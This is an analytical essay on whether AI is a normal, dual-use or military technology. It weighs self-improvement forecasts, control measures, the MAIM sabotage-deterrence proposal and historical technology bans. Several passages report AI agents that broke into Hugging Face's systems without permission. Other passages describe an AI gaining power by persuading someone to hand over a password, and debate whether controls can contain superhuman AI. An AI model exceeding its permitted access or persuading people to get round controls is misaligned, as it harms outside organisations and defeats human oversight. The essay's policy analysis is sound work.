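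The share of research work that AI leads doesn't translate directly into speed. If the 26% of work that Claude leads at Anthropic took no time, and people did the rest at their old pace, research there would go 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. If Claude led 90%, it would go ten times as fast. The real gain could be larger, since AI also speeds up the work that people lead. But it could be smaller, because Claude's work isn't instant and researchers may spend much of their time waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of processors.

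Some outside evidence suggests that the remaining work is hard to automate. In two cases, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the results both times. Two cases are too few for a general conclusion, but they are consistent with the gap between writing code and releasing software.

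Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, have also examined a more impressive claim. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. They pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines, and that Google hadn't released it or the code. Google also hadn't reported checking whether the agents had copied one of the many simple operating systems that students post online. But they accepted that the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods on some tasks without getting stuck. This matters because automated research would require long stretches of unsupervised work.

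In 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan expected automation in AI research to increase gradually, without a single moment at which AI began to improve itself. The AI Futures Project agrees that there may be no such moment, but argues that continuous progress can still be dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is steep if Anthropic's ratings are right, but it is only one company's measure over a short period.

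Kapoor and Narayanan's deeper reason for not worrying about self-improvement is that they think most limits on AI are external, so a better design can't remove them. For example, a two-year drug trial takes two years however quickly an AI invents the drug. A highly capable AI might still save years by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail. The AI Futures Project goes further and imagines AI persuading officials to cut bureaucratic requirements. The guide in AI as Normal Technology admits in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

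### Power and intelligence

Kapoor and Narayanan don't think AI would necessarily become dangerous even if it became far more intelligent than people. They distinguish a system's capability, which is how well it can solve the tasks it receives, from its power, which is its ability to change the world around it. Developers determine a system's capability, but its power also depends on what people allow it to do.

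They illustrate the difference with a description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei's AI can prove unsolved theorems and write excellent novels, which are capabilities. It can also order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions, but only if someone lets it. An AI might know more medicine than any researcher and still be unable to do a medical researcher's job, because society won't let it run large experiments on patients.

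Critics reply that intelligence is a good way to get power. The blogger oliviahelens grants that the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent, but notes that they hire physicists. The AI Futures Project mocks the idea that intelligence is too vague to compare. It points out that size is equally hard to define, since a long, thin snake could count as larger or smaller than a person, but everyone knows that a jumbo jet is larger than a person. Similarly, people can argue about whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but he was clearly more intelligent than a tree shrew.

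The distinction between capability and power is weakest in cases like the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had not given its agents permission to enter another company's computers, but their skill at hacking gave them that power anyway. An AI could also gain power through persuasion, for example by talking someone into giving it a password. Kapoor and Narayanan could answer that the agents got out because OpenAI's controls were poor, and that better ones would have kept them in. That is probably true of those agents, but extending it to a more capable system assumes that defences will improve at least as fast as the AI.

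People who see AI as a normal technology favour controls that don't rely on the AI to behave well. A company can audit a system before using it, monitor it while it works, and give it access only to the files it needs. Proponents compare these controls with defences against phishing, in which criminals send emails to trick people into revealing passwords. The best defences filter suspicious messages and block malicious websites, and don't rely on word processors refusing to write dishonest emails.

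The AI Futures Project thinks such controls are useful for systems of roughly human ability but not beyond it. It compares a superhuman AI to a hostile intelligence service. Good passwords protect an ordinary person from ordinary criminals, but the CIA, which has to guard against foreign spies, must also find out whether its own employees are loyal. By analogy, developers would need an AI that has no motive to get around the controls. The two sides therefore agree about present systems more than they seem to, and they disagree about future ones because they have different expectations of how capable AI will become.

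Kapoor and Narayanan also expect businesses to insist on control, because a poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. The opposing argument is that companies in a race will accept more errors to move faster. The events of 2026 partly support both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work, but only after their agents had broken into other organisations.

### Whether gradual means normal

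*AI is Not Normal Technology* mainly argues that AI could change the world slowly and still be unlike anything before it. oliviahelens reads Kapoor and Narayanan as inferring from AI's gradual impact that it is continuous with past technologies, and from this continuity that it is normal. She argues that neither step follows. If a bank takes ten years to adopt AI, the delay is evidence about banks, not about AI. She writes that the job market may well still be recognisable in 2035, but that this doesn't show what it will look like in 50 years. Earlier technologies helped people act on their thoughts, whereas AI can do some of the thinking.

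*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related complaint that the world Narayanan himself expects would be highly abnormal, however slowly it arrived. He expects AI to automate a broad range of tasks and growing parts of many occupations.

Much of this dispute is about the word "normal". Kapoor and Narayanan answer that they are only recommending that people treat AI as they have treated other powerful general-purpose technologies, not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. But the objection also exposes a gap in the original argument. The time that slow change gives people is only useful if they can still correct their mistakes at the end of it. A company could hand its decisions to AI one at a time over 20 years and find that none of its staff still knew how to make them.

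A reader of AI as Normal Technology asked what evidence would refute the thesis if slow or fast diffusion, and small or great harm, can all count as normal. The guide makes this hard to answer, because it describes the thesis as almost a tautology for those who accept it and warns that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind. That is consistent, since the argument is about diffusion rather than capability, but it means the thesis needs tests that don't depend on how capable new models are.

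Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the best possible performance in both areas, because much of the outcome depends on chance.

According to oliviahelens, the prediction about forecasting is at risk of failing. The Forecasting Research Institute finds that language models already outperform the median member of the public. The gap between the models and the best human forecasters is about 20%, and the institute's straight-line projection closes it by mid-2027. To refute the prediction, the models would have to do clearly better than a team of trained forecasters, not just match the best humans. On persuasion, she cites an experiment in which GPT-4, using personal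 information about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most one-on-one debates. But changing someone's opinion in a debate is much easier than getting them to harm themselves.

The AI Futures Project is suspicious of the predicted limit because it would be a coincidence if forecasting stopped improving just as AI arrived. Someone writing in 1980 might have taken professional pundits for the best possible forecasters. By 2010 researchers had identified "superforecasters" who did better, and teams with software later did better still. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that they never claimed the limit was fixed, and that better data and tools, including AI, can improve human forecasts too. This clarification is fair, but it creates a new difficulty, because if people's performance includes whatever they can do with AI, then AI can hardly ever outperform them.

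Chess players once made a similar argument. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. In 1996 Levy predicted that Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading player, would beat IBM's Deep Blue by six games to none. Kasparov won that match 4–2 and lost the rematch a year later. He went on to promote advanced chess, played by the human-computer teams that Gwern describes. In oliviahelens's account, the human partner had stopped adding anything by about 2013. Chess is unusually self-contained, so the same won't necessarily happen in medicine or law, but the example is still a reason not to assume that a person will always improve the combination.

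### Attackers don't have to reorganise

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge an important exception to the argument from slow diffusion. A company has to train its staff and change its procedures before it benefits from AI, but a criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers can start as soon as he has a capable model.

Thompson thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it develops abilities that even its makers don't expect, including some that could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. He concludes that this justifies extraordinary government action, such as preventing companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

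Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), lists three features that make an intervention extraordinary. It restricts people because of harm that hasn't yet happened. It burdens companies that didn't directly cause the harm, as when a government blocks a model because criminals might misuse it. And it bypasses the usual democratic process, for example through an emergency order. The more of these features an intervention has, the more justification it needs.

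They also doubt that such measures would work for long. Making a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the techniques for building AI are widely known. They estimate that models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best ones. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities out of reach would have to restrict downloadable models, then paid access to other models, and perhaps eventually the publication of research. They ask supporters of extraordinary measures to say in advance where they would stop.

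Instead, they want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their best evidence comes from computer security. For years, programs called fuzzers have searched software for weaknesses by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs, on a scale no person could match. Society didn't ban this "superhuman" ability, and anyone can download a fuzzer. Defenders still got more out of fuzzers than attackers did, partly because a company can test its own software more thoroughly than an outsider can.

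The essay acknowledges that this did not go smoothly. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds brought down some of the largest shopping sites. AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, and schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices are especially exposed. Proposed remedies include using AI to find weaknesses in their systems before criminals do, and paying outside experts to report any they find. For biological weapons, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, since an attacker needs physical supplies and practical skill as well as information. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

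Fuzzers are an encouraging precedent, but a fuzzer only finds a weakness, and a skilled person then has to work out how to exploit it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked out how to get in themselves. That reduces the skill an attacker needs, and may weaken the advantage defenders have had.

On this view, laws written specifically to prevent an AGI catastrophe would be premature. The reasoning, according to Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars review one another's work, is that lawmakers who act now would probably aim at the wrong targets. Resilience is attractive because it doesn't require them to predict which danger will materialise.

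However, it requires many institutions to act, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves argue that institutions change slowly. They concede that the American government has a poor record of passing laws, funding them and coordinating its agencies, and that its policies on resilience have been underwhelming so far. They still think repairing the ordinary process is better than relying on emergency powers, because the government will need that process for the next dangerous technology too. But if the best models' abilities become widely available within months, a school district that needs several years to replace its computers will face the attacks long before it has the defences. Even a short delay in releasing a dangerous model could help such institutions. The essay accepts this in part, describing voluntary testing before release as a mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare.

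## The argument that AI is a military technology

Governments do much more about military technology than ask a company to delay a product. They keep research secret, block exports and plan for an enemy using the technology against them. People who classify AI as a military technology expect governments to treat it the same way.

AI clearly belongs to the class of technologies that are useful to armed forces, but that class includes both canned food and plutonium, and treaties cover only some of its members. The forecast for AI depends on which of these technologies it resembles, and people give three different answers. In the weapon version of the argument, AI is like the atom bomb. In the dual-use version, it is like rockets or enriched uranium, which have both civilian and military uses. In the enabling version, it is like electricity, which is not a weapon but changed almost everything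 armed forces do.

| Version | Secrecy | State control | Rivalry | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is a weapon | Governments hide the research | Governments own or direct development | States race for a decisive lead, then deter one another | Slow, because states guard the materials and methods |
| AI is dual-use | Governments and companies hide the most dangerous parts | Licences, inspections and screening of customers | Each state suspects that a rival's civilian work has a military purpose | Fast through trade, except where controls work |
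| AI is an enabler | Little, because most of the knowledge is commercial | Armed forces depend on companies | A long contest between industries | The basic technology spreads widely, but skilled use may not |

### AI as an enabler, like electricity

The enabling version is common among scholars of military innovation. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, argued that AI resembles electricity or the combustion engine more than a missile, a submarine or a tank. A report from CNAS (2018), a defence policy think tank in Washington, made the same comparison. A missile does one job, but AI can steer a drone, search a video for vehicles or help a commander plan a battle. Project Maven, a US programme for analysing drone footage, needs much the same image recognition as an app that tags holiday photos.

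A military that has a new technology won't necessarily use it well. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was so committed to battleships that it wanted carrier planes mainly to spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as floating airfields and transformed war at sea.

Horowitz predicts who will gain from an innovation by asking how much it costs, how far an organisation has to change to use it, and whether businesses want it. Merchants wanted railways for shipping goods, so dense networks spread around the world and no army could keep a lasting lead in them. Stealth technology has no such commercial market, and few countries can copy it.

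A drone that flies itself can look identical to one with a remote pilot, because only the software differs. AI comes mostly from companies, which suggests that it will spread fast, so Horowitz thought it might narrow the gap between the strongest armed forces and the rest. But he also described how the gap could widen. If the most useful military AI came out of secret defence research, or if few countries could afford the computing power to train it, the early leaders would keep a large advantage.

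Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, such as a program that only plays Go. Today's leading models are far more general and very expensive to train, which favours the richest countries. But a country doesn't have to train the best model to use a good one. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that downloadable models are at most a few months behind the leading ones, any army can download a nearly current model for free.

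Having the model may not be enough for a weaker military to catch up with a stronger one. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, accept the comparison with electricity but doubt that general-purpose technologies make armed forces more equal. They note that scholars had barely studied electricity's effects on war, and one review of 60 military innovations left it out.

They expect a general-purpose technology to help armed forces through many separate improvements rather than a single decisive weapon. They also expect it to make the whole economy more productive, so that a country can produce more of everything its forces need. They expect most of these benefits to take decades to arrive, for the same reasons that factories were slow to gain from electric motors.

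The history of electricity fits this well. In the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, the French used searchlights to reveal the Prussian army around Paris. The Royal Navy introduced electric firing in the early 1870s, but by 1914 only about half its battle fleet could fire its guns together from a central trigger. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to do so fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. Radar relied on a discovery from 1888 but became important only in the Second World War. By 1960, electrical equipment made up 30% of the cost of a British warship.

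Ding and Dafoe's main claim is that the gains go to armed forces with a strong civilian industry behind them. They test this by comparing Russia with Britain before and during the First World War. The Russian military had advanced electric mines, and in 1904 it pioneered jamming enemy signals. It also paid for research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and too few engineers, and it imported essential parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans obtained detailed Russian marching orders and captured 100,000 men.

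Russia's whole economy was less developed than Britain's, so the electrical industry may not have caused Russia's failure with radio and telephones. To check this, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which had almost no civilian uses at the time. Russia entered the war with 18 diesel-electric submarines, some of them as good as any foreign ones. If general backwardness had caused the failure, it should have held back the submarines just as much.

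The check helps, but it covers only two countries and one general-purpose technology. The comparison is also imperfect, because submarines used electric motors and Russia depended on Germany for the submarines' engines. Ding and Dafoe themselves warn against generalising from a single case.

They also set a stricter standard than Horowitz for when a technology has spread. By their standard, an army with one dynamo hasn't electrified, and an army that has downloaded a language model hasn't adopted AI. I think this is right, but AI may still differ from electricity. Unlike a dynamo, an AI agent can do some of the skilled work of adoption, such as writing software and explaining how to use it. If agents can stand in for scarce engineers, weaker armed forces may catch up much faster than Russia did. They would still need enough processors to run the agents, and officers willing to change how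 they work.

### Telling military use from civilian use

Rivals could avoid a long contest by agreeing to limit a technology, but each would want to check that the other complied. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines why this is harder for some technologies than for others. Almost everything has both civilian and military uses, so the label "dual-use" applies to ships and explosives as much as to AI. The paper replaces the label with two variables.

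Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. A battleship's guns and armour set it apart from a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs.

Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Nuclear technology is expensive and has few uses. Satellites were also limited at first to a few scientific and spying missions, but they now support activities as different as shipping and missile strikes.

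If military use is hard to distinguish, inspectors have to look closely. If the technology has many uses, a close look gives away too much. An inspector who visits a drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones may also learn the weak points of every other drone it builds. States can often manage one of these problems, but the two together usually prevent an agreement:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
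|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: best prospects for limits | Warships: limits are possible if states can check from a distance |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear material: limits are possible with close inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, modern satellites: worst prospects |

The military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union launched missiles and spacecraft with the same boosters from the same sites, and American analysts struggled to separate the two programmes. They could tell them apart later, once the Soviet Union had put its missiles into hardened silos and kept launching spacecraft from open pads.

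Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the worst cell. A model that finds weaknesses in a bank's own software can also find them in an enemy's, and converting it from defence to attack may take only a new prompt. Lawmakers can separate military from civilian uses, as the EU AI Act does by excluding purely military systems, but an inspector couldn't tell from a model's weights who would use it or why. Thousands of businesses and several branches of the armed forces may also use the same weights, so no government would want a rival to examine them.

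However, the record behind this forecast contains nothing quite like AI. Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 weapons and weapon platforms, such as ships and aircraft. They left out enablers, which are technologies that only support or improve weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors. They didn't want to count the lack of a treaty limiting electricity as evidence for their theory, because states would gain little from such a treaty. If AI is an enabler, they are extrapolating from cyber weapons and satellites. States might also have much stronger reasons to limit a dangerous AI than they had to limit electricity.

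Some parts of AI are also easier to observe than others. A satellite can photograph a data centre large enough to train a leading model, but the photograph doesn't show whether the model will write advertisements or malware. Rivals could avoid having to distinguish military AI from civilian AI by limiting the size of all training runs, but they would have to give up some of the civilian benefits.

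Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states should agree on how to behave instead of trying to limit the technology. For example, two governments could promise not to use AI to attack each other's hospitals, and neither would have to open its laboratories. The drawback is that a victim can respond only after the damage is done.

### How closely AI resembles nuclear material

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, yet governments have restricted its spread, largely by controlling enriched uranium and plutonium. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded a company that supplies training data, want governments to treat advanced AI chips the same way (*Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025).

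People who argue that AI is a military technology point out that leading AI companies spend most of their money on computing. They also cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. They conclude that more chips make a more capable model, much as more fissile material makes a larger explosion.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and many of them discuss where this comparison breaks down. It helps to consider chips and weights separately:

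| | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced AI chips | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Hard to make, in large plants | Hard to make, and few companies can | Expensive to train, almost free to copy |
| Visibility | Radiation helps detectors find it | No radiation, though large data centres are visible from space | A computer file |
| Copying | Impossible | Impossible without a chip factory | Easy for anyone with access |
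| Civilian value | Electricity and a few special uses | Useful across most of the economy | Useful across most of the economy |
| Usual owner | Governments, or companies under close supervision | Companies | Companies, and anyone who has downloaded them |

Chips compare fairly well with uranium as something governments can control. A government can license each sale, record who has the chips and send inspectors to count them. Engineers can also build controls into chips, which they can't do with uranium. A chip could estimate roughly which country it is in from how long signals take to reach it from several known places, and stop working if someone had smuggled it abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that such features won't be perfectly secure.

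Model weights are a much worse match for fissile material. A thief can copy them and leave the original in place, whereas someone whose plutonium is stolen has less of it and will probably notice. Hatz notes that releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. Controls on chips would still matter, because a thief with few chips can run only a few copies of a large model.

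The amount of computing needed to train a dangerous model can also fall, whereas the minimum amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends mainly on physics and hasn't changed much since the 1940s. If researchers find better training methods, a developer may need far fewer chips to reach the same ability, and a limit on computing that once kept dangerous models out of reach will stop working.

The nuclear precedent also suggests that secrets are hard to keep. Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atom bombs. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord concluded that even if AI companies matched the project's security, their main ideas would leak and their rivals would stay close behind. The Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium after learning the ideas, but someone spying on an AI company may be able to steal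 the finished product.

Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even when the two things are very different. It can supply concepts such as deterrence and show which policies are likely to fail. For example, in 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union saw this as an attempt to preserve American dominance and rejected it, which suggests that rivals won't accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it doesn't justify predicting that AI will follow the same course.

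In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that accidents with civilian AI are better compared to nuclear power than to nuclear weapons, the comparison people often make. States raced to build bombs but not power stations. People who lived near the stations feared accidents, and in many countries the public reaction held the industry back. If civilian AI is like nuclear power, accidents would make companies more careful, whereas an arms race would make them less careful.

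This argument works best for harm that falls on people close to the developer or its customers. A hospital that buys a faulty AI system will complain and may sue. But OpenAI paused some of its training after the break-in at Hugging Face, even though the harm fell on an outsider. Kapoor and Narayanan also limit the comparison to civilian AI and agree that military AI is a concern.

### Deterrence by sabotage

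Hendrycks and colleagues make the most detailed case for treating AI like nuclear weapons. They think comparisons with electricity and software overlook the danger to national security, and compare AI instead with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies. These also have peaceful uses, so the comparison partly treats AI as a dual-use technology. But the strategy Hendrycks and colleagues propose borrows heavily from the Cold War, and it focuses mainly on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work.

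If one state tries to build a superintelligence before anyone else and loses control of it, every country is in danger. If the state keeps control, it may be able to dominate its rivals. Either way, the rivals have a strong reason to stop the project, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they could do so quite easily. Each state should realise that its rivals would sabotage such a project, and so decide not to start one.

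They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because the victim could still destroy the attacker. The possible attacks form a ladder:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and learn what they are building.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil the training, for example by tampering with the data.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the data centre's cooling or its power supply.
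4. Missiles or saboteurs destroy the data centre.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They don't think a state could escape this position by burying its data centres, because construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. They advise governments to make the escalation ladder clear to one another and to build data centres far from cities, to keep sabotage from turning into war. They also want rivals to be able to inspect one another's projects closely enough to tell a dangerous one from an ordinary chatbot service.

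The argument depends on AI giving one state a sudden and enormous lead. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up AI development only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year. Ding and Dafoe's history of electricity is evidence against such a sudden lead, since no navy gained a decisive advantage from electricity in a year. If AI helps armed forces through thousands of small improvements, a rival will have decades to respond and little reason to bomb a data centre. The case for deterrence therefore depends on whether the AI Futures Project or Kapoor and Narayanan are right about self-improving AI.

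Even if a sudden lead is possible, sabotage is less reliable than nuclear deterrence because a rival would have to guess when to act. A large nuclear attack is hard to overlook, but a training run may look much the same from outside whether it will produce a slightly better chatbot or a superintelligence, and even the developers may not know which. A rival that acted too early could start a conflict over a harmless product. If it waited until training was finished, the owner could already have sent copies of the weights elsewhere. The inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend would help, but they would require each side to show its most valuable technology to a rival, which is the problem Vaynman and Volpe describe.

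Sabotage also mostly just causes delay. The victim can repair the damage and train the model again, perhaps in secret. Hendrycks and colleagues partly accept this. They say the standoff isn't meant to last for decades, and hope that states will use the time to agree on ways to check one another's work.

A further difficulty is that a developer who mistakes secret sabotage for a bug will try again. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so a careful saboteur can leave few signs. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage because it avoids a diplomatic crisis, and they could argue that deterrence needs only a general awareness that sabotage is possible. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, since outsiders can't easily tell a sabotaged run from one that failed on its own.

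Under the weapon version, we should also expect governments to accept more danger than a company would. Before the first atom bomb test, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials afraid of losing an AI race would accept a more than 10% chance of losing control.

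Deterrence doesn't work on terrorists, who may not care about retaliation and have no data centres to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues propose restricting terrorists' access to chips, model weights and dangerous abilities. They argue that AI will help attackers more than defenders in some areas, because power grids and water systems often run old software that nobody can update quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan would put more effort into strengthening such systems.

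### What governments and companies have done

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which fits both the weapon version and the dual-use version. Its later decisions fit the dual-use version better. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. A government would be very unlikely to sell weapons-grade uranium to a rival on those terms. The chip sales may not have amounted to much. In August 2026, HotHardware reported that Nvidia had assumed no data-centre sales in China in its latest revenue forecast, although the forecast alone doesn't show which government's rules were responsible.

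Military spending on AI has so far fit the enabling version of the argument. In July 2025, the US defence department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. These companies had developed their AI mainly for civilian customers, and the department wanted to adapt the models to its own needs. Ding and Dafoe would expect the armed forces to rely on civilian companies like this. For the atom bomb, by contrast, the government had to create the industry itself, in a project that used 0.4% of American GDP. The AI contracts are not yet evidence that the armed forces have become more effective.

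Relying on companies also means bargaining with them. In 2026, the defence department and Anthropic were in dispute over terms of use, the rules a company sets for what customers may do with its models. A government that owned its AI as it owns its warheads would have no such terms to dispute, which is evidence against the weapon version. The dispute also limits the comparison with electricity, since power companies don't usually restrict how an army uses their power. However, private ownership may not let a company decide the terms alone, because a government can cancel its contracts or pass a law.

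Companies have also begun to restrict some abilities themselves. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety framework. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full hacking abilities. The version on general release refuses advanced hacking requests. This strongly supports the dual-use version, because office workers use the same model that attackers could use, and safeguards are the main barrier between the two uses. The restriction also resembles the controls that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, except that a company decided who would get access. It will keep these abilities from criminals only until someone steals the weights or a downloadable model matches them.

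Relations between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, seem to fit the military comparison better. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported. Governments don't set up incident channels like this for ordinary software. Hendrycks and colleagues would welcome an incident channel, since it could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack.

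But a channel and a dialogue don't require either country to limit what it builds or to admit inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe would expect this kind of cooperation for a technology that is widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. If the two governments later agreed to count each other's chips or inspect each other's data centres, that would be much better evidence that AI can be controlled like nuclear material.

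## Whether useful or military technologies have ever been held back

Some people think the United States and China will never sign such an agreement, on the grounds that no government has given up a technology as useful as AI. In September 2023, during a week of debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether to pause AI research, Manheim argued for an international moratorium on the most dangerous systems. A commenter, apparently Monroe, replied that nobody in the last 150 years had effectively banned any "very powerful, short term useful, profitable or military technologies". He offered to bet up to $1,000 that Manheim couldn't find a counterexample.

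The reply makes a familiar kind of argument:

1. Advanced AI is very powerful, useful in the short term, and valuable to businesses or armed forces.
2. Nobody has effectively banned a technology like that in 150 years.
3. AI does not differ from those technologies in whatever made them hard to ban.

So attempts to ban or pause AI will fail.

Monroe cites the historical record and also explains why he thinks profitable technologies are rarely held back. A society that feels less disgust at such a technology grows richer, buys more of it, and comes to own more of the world, so other societies have to drop their objections to keep up. He accepts that people have left a few technologies largely unused, such as human genetic engineering. But he thinks these offered small, distant rewards that one mistake could wipe out, whereas AI can earn back its cost within a year.

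### Manheim's counterexamples

Manheim named two technologies, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and human cloning. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, but scientists found that these gases were destroying the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed to limit CFCs, and later to phase them out, so industry had to switch to more expensive alternatives. The United Nations condemned human cloning in a declaration, despite its promise for medicine. Manheim admitted that neither example was exactly what the commenter had in mind. He thought both fitted the description, but that the bet's terms were too vague for anyone to settle it.

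Human cloning is the weaker example. The 2005 UN declaration on it isn't binding. Many countries ban cloning a person, but the United States has no federal ban, and nobody is known to have cloned a person there either. Low demand and the risk of serious harm to the babies may have done as much as any ban to prevent it.

CFCs were useful and profitable, but the companies that made them could also sell the replacements, and people kept their refrigerators. Nobody has a safer replacement that can do everything people hope for from advanced AI. But Manheim wanted to stop developers from building untested systems that are unsafe by default, not to ban all AI, and people could have kept the models they already had.

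Manheim also argued that AI is only useful if it is safe, and that building unsafe AI is a complex form of Russian roulette with all of civilisation at stake. This is a good reason for a government to want a ban, but it doesn't show that the government will get one. The commenter's claim was about short-term usefulness, and unsafe AI can be profitable for a while even if it eventually causes a disaster. Developers also act on their own estimate of the danger, which may be too low. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were unsafe, yet OpenAI went on developing and selling agents.

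### Nine cases

Two examples can't settle how often people have decided not to develop, deploy or spread a technology when they could have. Katja Grace, who argued in a 2022 essay for slowing AI down, lists many more, including fracking and genetically modified food. In her most striking example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Maas, who collected the 55 comparisons for AI, argued in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that such restraint is more common than people assume.

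The table below covers nine well-known cases, three of which need explanation. Blinding lasers are weapons designed to destroy soldiers' eyesight permanently. Recombinant DNA combines genes from different organisms, and in 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop some of these experiments until they understood the risks. Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily, so that scientists can study them.

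| Technology | Usefulness and profit | Military value | Ease of checking | Restraint and how long it lasted | Known violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | No civilian market, though medicine uses similar research | Potentially very high, but hard to control | Very hard, since a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory | Treaties against use since 1928 and possession since 1975 | A huge secret Soviet programme |
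| Chemical weapons | Little profit, though industry uses many of the ingredients | Moderate | Fairly hard, but inspectors can visit factories | Treaties against use since 1928 and possession since 1997 | Iraq in the 1980s, Syria in the 2010s |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | No civilian market for bombs, a large one for reactors | Very high | Fairly easy at declared sites, hard at secret ones | Treaty since 1970 | North Korea built bombs, and others tried |
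| Blinding lasers | Arms sales only | Moderate | Hard, since armies use other lasers for aiming | Treaty since 1998 | None clearly established |
| CFCs | Very useful and profitable | Low | Fairly easy, by measuring the air | Treaty since 1989 | Illegal production in China in the 2010s |
| Human cloning | Speculative | Low and very slow | Hard | National laws, and a UN declaration since 2005 | No verified birth |
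| Recombinant DNA | Very high, including cheap insulin | Possible use in biological weapons | Hard | Voluntary halt to some experiments for about seven months | None widely known |
| Gain-of-function research | Scientific value, little profit | Possible use in biological weapons | Easy for a funder to check its own grants | US pause in funding for some experiments, 2014 to 2017 | None widely known, but the pause left out other countries |
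| Civil nuclear power | Very useful, with mixed profits | Some, through bomb materials | Easy | Strict rules and public opposition in some countries since the 1970s | Few, but other countries kept building |

None of these cases is a perfect match for AI, which has both military value and a large civilian market. The technologies with the greatest military value had no large civilian market, and CFCs had a large market but little military value. The biologists who paused in 1974 gave up work that later became very profitable, but they paused for only a few months.

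### What counts as an effective ban

On the strictest reading, a ban is effective only if nobody breaks it, a standard that no country's ban on burglary meets. The bans on blinding lasers and human cloning may meet it, though few people seem to have badly wanted either technology. The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments may also meet it, but it lasted only months.

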